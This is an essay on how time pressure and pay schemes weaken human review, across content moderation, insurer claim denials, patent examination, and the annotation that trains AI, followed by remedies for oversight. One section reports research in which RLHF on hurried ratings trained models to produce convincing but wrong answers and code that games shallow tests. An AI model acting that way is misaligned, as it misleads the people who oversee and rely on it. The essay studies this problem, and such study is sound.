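Suppose a moderator is right about 90% of posts and the auditor about 95%, their mistakes are independent, and the only choices are to remove a post or leave it up. They will agree on 86% of posts (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), so the moderator's agreement score understates her accuracy. But if both have learned the same wrong reading of a rule, they will agree on the posts they both get wrong, and the score will be higher than it should be. A moderator who wants a high score has to predict the auditor's decision, which is usually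 but not always correct.

Accuracy also has the same weakness as the approval rate when most posts are harmless. If one flagged post in ten breaks the rules, a moderator who leaves everything up is 90% accurate.

A moderator's choice of posts also affects her measured accuracy. She might have a queue of 1,000 easy posts, which she judges correctly 98% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which she judges correctly 70% of the time. If she reviews them all, her accuracy is 93%. If she leaves the hard ones for somebody else, it rises to 98% and she finishes sooner. An audit that samples only completed decisions would therefore reward the avoidance that Chatterjee observed. To notice it, the employer would have to count unfinished items by difficulty, or assign posts at random as the Patent Office does.

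Audit scores are also much noisier than counts of finished items. A moderator with a true accuracy of 95% who has 50 decisions checked each week could easily score 90% one week and 100% the next. A manager who has to decide whom to warn will find the count much easier to defend.

### When software makes the first decision

Platforms are now giving much of this work to AI. In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports a similar shift at TikTok. Meta employees told The Guardian about "skeleton teams" and said some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

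If AI handles the easy posts, the remaining moderators need a lower quota. If half the posts take 10 seconds to review and half take 30, a moderator can review 1,440 of the mixture in eight hours but only 960 of the hard ones. An employer who keeps the old target after automating the easy posts in effect cuts the time for each hard decision by a third, from 30 seconds to 20.

Accounts differ on whether the AI does better than people. Employees told the Guardian that Meta's systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content and found 10% more actual violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

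Both could be true, since an average can improve while some languages get worse. Meta's statement also omits how much time the human reviewers had and who decided what counted as a mistake. If the reviewers were working at 19 seconds per post, the test shows only that the AI did better than hurried people, not careful ones. The employees' accounts include no error rate. Neither side reports how often moderators notice that the AI has made a wrong decision, which is the most important figure for oversight.

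### Doctors who sign off denials in bulk

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent far less time on each decision than the moderators did. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023.

The system was called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it would pay for each. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of the doctors said.

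Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In these accounts, a doctor signed every denial without making a medical judgement.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PXDX, said he had helped to build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare replied that its technology allowed fast decisions that complied with the law, but did not directly address whether it used such a system.

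Two Cigna members later sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reports.

Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for those two months. Lowering her target a little would have made no difference, because the company had designed the job on the assumption that nobody would read the files.

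In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid without review, and to save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. A proper review would have cost more than it saved, so these denials made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on them.

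None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said that the system simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. The one case ProPublica describes in detail shows only that the process can make mistakes. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for a patient who was himself a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

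### Which way does haste push a decision?

Hurried reviewers tend to make whichever decision takes the least work. For a patent examiner, that means granting the patent, because an approval needs almost no justification compared with a rejection. For the Cigna doctors, it meant confirming a denial that the software had already prepared.

| Reviewer | Easiest outcome | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
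| Patent examiner | Grant | A patent on something old or obvious |
| Moderator who has not opened a difficult post | Leave it up | A harmful post stays online |
| Moderator with a borderline post on the screen | Remove it | An acceptable post disappears |
| Insurer's doctor | Deny | A patient pays for a justified test |

The easiest outcome can differ from the official default. A coding agent's permission prompt, for example, refuses by default, since nothing runs until the developer answers, but in practice it favours approval because approving takes less work than refusing.

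An example shows the effect of the default. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are faulty. A reviewer with enough time finds decisive evidence on 90% of the items, while a hurried reviewer finds it on 60%. Both judge correctly when they have that evidence and otherwise follow the default.

| Default | Mistakes with enough time | Mistakes in a hurry | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 faulty items accepted | 80 faulty items accepted | From 82% to 88% |
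| Refuse | 80 sound items refused | 320 sound items refused | From 72% to 48% |

Haste quadruples the number of mistakes whether reviewers approve or refuse by default, but the mistakes harm different people. It also raises the approval rate under one default and lowers it under the other, so a manager has to know the default to interpret a change in the rate. In this example, refusing by default does less harm only if accepting a faulty item is more than four times as bad as refusing a sound one, and the rarer faults are, the higher that ratio has to be.

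In 2001 the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that few patents are ever disputed, so it may be cheaper to let examiners hurry and have courts closely examine the disputed patents later than to examine every application well. But Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every examiner the hours a GS-7 examiner gets would save more in litigation than it would cost in salaries.

Correcting a mistake later also depends on someone noticing it and having a reason to fight it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If 200 of every 1,000 denials were wrong, appeals could correct at most 50 of them, even if every appeal came from a wrongly denied patient and succeeded. These patients at least receive a letter, whereas a company that avoids a line of research because of a wrongly granted patent may not know that it has anything to challenge.

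## How does pay per task affect the people who label data for AI?

Hurried annotation can do wider damage than hurried patent examination, which affects only the patents the examiner handles. Developers train AI models on annotators' judgements, so the habits of hurried annotators can affect everyone who uses those models.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), an annotator typically sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that having people rate every answer during training would cost too much, so the reward model stands in for them and picks up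 their weaknesses.

In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust the scores until

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

fits the annotators' actual choices as closely as possible. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, A's score ends up about 2.2 points higher.

One careless choice among 100,000 barely changes the scores, but a shortcut that many annotators share does. Suppose annotators compare correct answers with better-written wrong ones. Careful annotators pick the correct answer 90% of the time. Hurried annotators are equally careful with only half of the pairs. For the rest, they either guess or pick the better-written answer.

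| Annotators | Correct answer chosen | Score of the correct answer minus score of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 2.2 |
| Hurried, guessing half the time | 70% | 0.8 |
| Hurried, choosing on style half the time | 45% | −0.2 |

When annotators guess, they weaken the signal, but the developer can make up for that by collecting more comparisons. Choosing on style instead reverses the signal, so the reward model gives higher scores to well-written wrong answers. More comparisons from the same annotators would only reinforce this mistake.

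### Does higher pay buy better ratings?

Many annotators earn a fixed sum per task, so their hourly wage depends on their speed. At 50 cents a task, someone who takes five minutes earns $6 an hour and someone who takes two minutes earns $15. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies here because the employer pays for finished items and can hardly see how much care went into them.

Paying workers more per task may not improve the quality of their work. Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than those who earned less.

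The form of payment did make a difference in this experiment. A quota system, which paid workers for a completed set of items, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. One possible reason is that workers on piece rates can do the easy items and skip the hard ones, as the Indian moderators did with difficult posts. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult real-world task and found that employers could use pay to trade quality for speed.

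Paying for accuracy can work better. In an experiment reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers earned 50 cents each for proofreading an article with 20 planted typos. Some could earn another dollar if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't, a difference of 6.5 percentage points in the catch rate.

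A third group got the extra dollar whatever they found, and improved just as much. The conditional bonus was cheaper, at 97 cents per worker in total rather than $1.50. The improvement seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that their workers did not know how many typos they had to find for their work to be accepted. On Mechanical Turk an employer can reject a piece of work, and the worker then loses the payment and some of her reputation. She therefore has more reason to work hard when the payment is larger. When the researchers promised payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos than without that promise, so fear of rejection had been improving quality about as much as the bonus did.

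In further experiments, a bonus of five cents had little or no effect. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos that others had found caught 1.9 more typos than workers who had to find five, although the two targets were nearly the same apart from their wording.

Ho and colleagues then tried accuracy bonuses on other tasks.

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
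| Finding typos | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Spotting differences between images | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect (95% accuracy without it) | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect (75% accuracy without it) | No |

Bonuses worked only on tasks where people who spent more time did better, so the researchers advise employers to check for that link in a small pilot first. The study covered only four tasks, and people who take longer may also be more skilled or conscientious. Still, bonuses did not help on the speech task, even though workers had plenty of room to improve and a dollar to gain, probably because they could not make out the words. An annotator who has to judge a chemistry answer without knowing any chemistry is in much the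 same position.

### Paying for agreement

To pay for accuracy, an employer has to know which answers are right. One method is to mix in test questions with known answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of annotation with AI help, used four questions that people in an earlier round had strongly agreed on. Questions chosen this way are likely to be easy. An annotator who skims and gets 90% of easy questions right has a 66% chance of passing all four, and the test shows little about how she handles hard cases. Over several weeks she may also learn to recognise the test questions and save her effort for them.

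Employers can instead pay annotators for agreeing with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, summarised in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), compared many incentive schemes, and two did best. One docked workers' pay when they disagreed with others. The other, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked workers to give their own answers and predict other people's, and rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. Each scheme raised the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost half an answer.

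Agreement is easy to fake, though. Suppose annotators label posts as harmless or harmful, 90% of the posts are harmless, and honest annotators are right 90% of the time. Two honest annotators will agree on 82% of the posts, while two who label every post harmless without reading it will agree on all of them and earn more.

An existing scheme called *correlated agreement* removes that advantage. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this scheme. It also compares one annotator's label for a post with the other's label for a different post, and subtracts how often those match. Annotators who always give the same label match just as often on different posts, so they score zero. But if both copy their labels from the same AI, they agree on every post, and their labels still vary from post to post. In this example, if the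 AI is also right 90% of the time, they score far higher than honest annotators.

Zhang and colleagues' fix requires the employer to collect labels from an AI as well, and to compare different posts only when the AI gave them the same label. Annotators who copy that AI then agree with each other as often on different posts as on the same post. The table shows the scores in percentage points.

| What both annotators do | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Zhang and colleagues' version |
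|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 82 | 12 | 7 |
| Label everything harmless | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the same AI | 100 | 30 | 0 |

The fix is weaker if annotators use a different AI from the employer's, because the two models' answers will not match exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of human labels and five kinds of AI model, then simulated the cheating. They found the method robust against people who copy an AI or answer at random on some questions. Catching someone who works out her own answer and then mixes it with the AI's may still require many known answers. The study did not test how real annotators would respond to this pay scheme.

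### What are the jobs like?

Advertised pay for training AI varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, shows one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and another advertising $24.

Advertised rates overstate earnings if annotators spend unpaid hours waiting or training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers unpaid waiting and training, along with low wages, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. The workers in Ho and colleagues' study did well with a vague target, but they knew that the employer was counting typos. An annotator who does not know what her employer measures cannot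 tell where extra care would be rewarded, but she can always see how many tasks she has finished.

Much of the better-paid work now involves more than a quick choice between two answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to AI. She joined Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project was to write questions that users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and she liked the work.

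The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later said it had been cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. This time she had to rate chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. She was afraid that this project would stop too, so she worked until she could not stay awake.

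An annotator paid by the hour has less reason to rush each item, but if her work is insecure, she has a reason to keep rating when she is too tired to do it well. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people training AI also include full-time employees who do it outside working hours. They may be tired before they start. These accounts come from individual workers and don't measure how many ratings were wrong as a result.

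Cheap labels can also become expensive if many have to be discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports paying online workers $40.98 per 100 examples, but discarding the answers of 23 of the 41 workers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. The students were also more accurate than the online workers who described themselves as experts in English (81% against 69%), but the student group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

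### Annotators who ask an AI

An annotator can also save effort by giving the task to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated that at least a third of Mechanical Turk workers did so when summarising research abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found a similar share on Prolific, a platform used mostly by academic researchers. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so they could not copy it, the share fell from 28% to 16%.

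These estimates became well known, but they are weak evidence about other tasks, because summarising is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Later studies measured different things and got very different results.

| Data collected | Platform | What researchers measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Workers using AI to write a summary | 33–46% |
| 2023 | Prolific | Workers using AI to write a summary | 33–35% |
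| Summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk | People showing signs of AI use in a short survey | 84% |
| Summer 2025 | Prolific | People showing signs of AI use in a short survey | 8% |
| December 2022 to February 2026 | Prolific | Submissions completed with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

The 2025 figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which had about 50 people in each group and looked mainly for copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any particular answer came from an AI, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. Another study, which looked for AI agents that complete surveys without human involvement, found a gap in the same direction. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, answers on Mechanical Turk appeared to come from chatbots 16% of the time. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific,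 which ran the study, puts the rate at 1% or less on every other type of platform.

The last row of the table is the most direct measurement. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they did so on only 1% of submissions. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted work. The true rate may be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

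Half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed responses, similar to an annotator's comparison of two outputs. Prolific's AI detector checks only free text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, including all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI. Workers therefore had almost no financial reason to avoid ChatGPT, but most of them still did the work themselves. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the multitask model, in which people do no unrewarded checking.

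It is unclear whether pay per task drives people to use AI. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, people who showed signs of AI use took longer than the others, a median of ten minutes instead of six, though that difference could be due to chance. They may have wanted to save effort more than time, or have been doing several jobs at once. Employers who look for cheats by their speed may therefore miss some of them. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers gave unusually fast completion as a sign. A registered trial with about 3,000 participants, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), is due to finish at the end of 2026 and should give a better answer.

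All of these figures come from research platforms. Annotators who work for AI companies' contractors have different pay, supervision and tasks, so they may use AI much more or much less.

### What do annotators miss when time is short?

Wen and colleagues tested how people with limited time judge a model before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Participants earned more money for accurate judgements and had no other work to do during the test.

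| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Arguments that untimed judges would believe | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Answers that chatbot users would prefer | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. The judges were not slacking, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs written by the trained model.

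In the figures from before training, judges were wrong about 41% to 43% of the story questions, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Even with undivided attention and a reward for accuracy, three minutes was hardly enough to do better than chance. Wen and colleagues had no group with more time, so the experiment cannot show how much an extra ten minutes would have helped.

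However, the time limit applied to the people who tested the models, not to those whose ratings trained them. The programming task comes closest to showing how hurried ratings affect training. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model learned to write incorrect programs that passed all the students' tests, and its code was harder to read. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the harm came from basing rewards on superficial checks, not from the training method.

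The story results are in more doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories short. In roughly 87% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. When they used a newer model, gave both models the full text and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They repeated only one of the two story experiments and did not rerun the tests with people.

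*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is reasonable, given how little the judges achieved in three minutes. But it means the experiment shows what could happen with very poor supervision, while the original paper had presented the setup as standard practice. The critics also found text cut off in about 30% of the problems in the programming task, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the result there.

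If annotators have time to check only how an answer looks, training on their ratings can produce answers that look right to them but are wrong. This conclusion is better supported than the broader claim that RLHF normally makes models more misleading, which developers should not assume.

### Have AI raters replaced people?

AI now does much of the simpler rating. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model, instead of people, compares answers for harmlessness by following written principles. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which AI matched or beat online workers at labelling text, but notes that they mostly involved simple labels, not complex judgement. In Sehgal and colleagues' own study, for example, an AI model searched the chat histories for signs of assistance, and people labelled only 100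 submissions to check it.

Such a model does not get tired or earn more by hurrying, but it repeats its own mistakes across the whole data set. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that researchers cannot predict when or how AI labels will fail, and that as few as 100 human labels protected better against false findings than sophisticated statistical corrections to AI labels. A company could therefore spend the same budget on far fewer human ratings and give annotators much more time for each one.

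AI companies still want human judgement, as the thousands of advertised jobs show, but they increasingly pay professionals to write lists of what counts as a good answer, as Katya did. Developers can use one list to judge many answers, so each hour of her work is more valuable, but her mistakes also affect more answers than an error in a single rating would. If she is rushing to finish before the project disappears and leaves out a requirement, no answer will lose marks for failing to meet it.

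## Which changes to reviewers' jobs help?

Katya might have written her lists more carefully if she had expected a specialist to question her about them the next day. An employer can create that expectation without hiring many people or buying new software, so this is one of the cheapest remedies for weak incentives.

### Making reviewers explain their decisions

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean expecting to have to explain one's decisions to someone. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, an obligation set in advance. The developer is responsible for every command she approves, but she isn't accountable for the fortieth if nobody will ask her about it.

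Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect in 2000, in one of the few studies of accountability and automation that Wilkins could find. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who expected to justify their speed did not. People seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. A manager who asks the developer every Friday why a feature is late is holding her accountable for speed, which did not reduce errors in the study.

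*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

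In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. They probably responded differently from the students because pilots already answer to their airline and to regulators, so an interview with a researcher adds little. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

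A hiring experiment gives more reason for doubt. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of a mock AI dashboard. Participants did this for two jobs, with up to ten minutes for each. Both times, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third, whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

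One group read a warning that such systems make errors. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read neither.

| | Control | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
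| Correct choices out of five, first task | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Correct choices out of five, second task | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened in the first task, while the reminder did not significantly change how much they checked. Neither significantly improved people's choices, but the experiment may have been too small to show an improvement. People who opened more pages did choose better, and the strength of that link suggests that seven extra pages would add about a quarter of a correct choice, a gain too small to detect reliably with groups of about 30 people. Unfortunately, people who had read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did.

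In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found much the same difference between instructions and information. Students in a simulated cockpit had six chances to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid. Those with ordinary training followed 3.8 on average. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance, and adding the word "Verify" to each message had no detectable effect. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6. But no form of training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid stayed silent and so gave them no cue to check.

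Telling the developer that the agent sometimes deletes shared branches when asked to tidy up could therefore help more than reminding her that she is responsible for every approval. The company could also add accountability by picking a few of her approvals at random each week and asking her to explain them to a colleague. According to a review by Lerner and Tetlock that Wilkins cites, accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because most experiments have been short. Weekly questions could sustain the effect or become another formality.

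### Planting errors among the real items

Airports have made seeded errors a routine part of screeners' work. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace the idea to earlier suggestions for people who watched radar screens or inspected factory goods.

In *threat image projection*, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It does this to about 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The screener gets a message if she misses the false threat. She also gets one when she finds it and when she raises an alarm over a bag without one, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. At many European airports, a screener whose catch rate falls below a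 minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Planted threats should help airport screeners by making threats less rare, giving screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and giving them a reason to look carefully at every bag. Screeners catch about 80% to 90% of the planted threats, but they might have caught nearly as many without regular practice, so that figure doesn't show how much the plants improve detection. Airports can't measure the improvement by counting the real threats they catch either, because real threats are too rare.

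There may also be too few planted prompts to make dangerous ones much less rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could not correct their answers missed over a third fewer targets at 10% prevalence than at 2%. If the developer sees 100 harmless prompts a day, her employer would need to add 11 dangerous ones to reach about 10%. Reviewing them would be tiresome, but at half a minute each it would take her less than six minutes a day.

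An employer who only wants to measure the developer's catch rate needs fewer plants per day but has to collect them over many weeks. Buser found that airports need about 100 plants per screener for a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means differences between screeners' scores are pure luck and 1 means luck plays no part. By the standard formula, 25 plants would give a reliability of only about 0.37. At two plants a day, the developer's employer would need ten working weeks to reach 100, and a manager who judged her on a single week's plants would mostly be rewarding luck. Fewer plants would be enough if developers differ in skill more than screeners do.

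Buser also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people try to carry real threat items through the checkpoint, and concluded that the planted images can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats. That is reassuring, because many of the planted images look fake, and screeners could learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. They would then score well while missing real weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

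A software company would face the same problem if its planted commands were cruder than the agent's own mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests detecting this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's real faults by her miss rate on independently planted ones. If she misses 60% of the agent's own faults and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the planted faults make her look much better than she is. The company could estimate the miss rate on real faults by showing reviewers old agent mistakes that were discovered later and that they haven't seen.

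Planting bugs in code also requires more care than planting pictures of guns. There is no actual gun, but a planted bug that a reviewer misses could reach customers unless someone removes it. Anthropic avoided this danger by changing only the text on the screen, but its experiment did not test whether planting errors regularly makes people more careful.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that when someone misses a planted test item, they should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score. If the company also uses the results for promotions, the developer has a good reason to learn to recognize the planted items.

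### Limiting the pace and the hours

A *workload ceiling* stops an employer from raising output by making reviewers rush. Under US federal rules, a laboratory worker who reads cervical smears for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread that number over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The rule directly protects the time spent on each item, but a laboratory can treat the maximum as a target, and five minutes may be too little for a difficult slide.

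Airport screening shows how hard it is to choose the right time limit. EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before taking a ten-minute break or moving to another position. Buser reports that this limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening. She and her colleagues had two groups of screeners inspect images for an hour, one with breaks every 20 minutes and one without. The breaks made no difference to performance. Both groups maintained their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, although how readily they reported a threat changed over the hour.

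In a four-month field study, screeners at a European airport worked in a separate room for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their catch rate fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. They got faster and rejected fewer bags as the session went on. Screeners who worked longer sessions did not report more distress, but people who found long sessions tiring may have chosen shorter ones. Buser suggests that airports consider extending the limit on session length to 30 or 40 minutes.

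An earlier study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, fits this pattern. Under a high workload, screeners' catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster and faster. Pace seems to matter more than session length, at least within an hour. Requiring breaks without lowering the daily quota would make matters worse, because reviewers would have to work faster between breaks.

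These studies concern people with no other work on their screens. The developer may instead be distracted by the payments page, in which case she needs protected time for reviewing. The best evidence for this is the 1993 flight simulation, in which people caught nearly all the monitor's failures when they had no other tasks. But her agent needs answers throughout the day. If she reviews only between two and three o'clock, it has to wait or, until then, take only actions that can be safely undone. The hour also comes out of her feature work, so she will be tempted to finish reviewing early if her Friday deadline stays the same.

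### Giving the checking to someone else

The developer benefits from approving her own agent's work because approval brings the payments page closer to completion. Mitchell and colleagues propose *role separation*, under which nobody oversees output they would gain from approving. They also want employers to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 6 supports a similar division of work. Hospitals that sent some alerts to pharmacists saw more of the advice accepted, though the alerts themselves also differed.

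*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (such as not being exhausted) and the intention to do the job properly. A separate oversight role mainly strengthens the reviewer's intention, but it can weaken her knowledge, because she did not ask for the payments page herself.

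The paper warns that oversight can also become monotonous and remote from the expertise a reviewer was hired for. In its workshops on AI grading, people were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or settling borderline cases than checking every answer. An employer could build a reviewing job around that kind of work and leave routine checks to software, although the workshops did not measure whether people who worked this way caught more errors.

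A separate reviewer is not automatically an independent one. Ghanem shows why with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two chances are independent for any particular task, the share of tasks that end with a missed error is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

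The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On the easy half, the agent gets 2% wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of its errors. On the hard half, the agent gets 18% wrong and the reviewer misses 70% of its errors. Averaged over the two halves, the agent's error rate is 10% and the reviewer's miss rate is 40%. Multiplying these averages gives missed errors in 4% of tasks, but the true figure is 6.4%.

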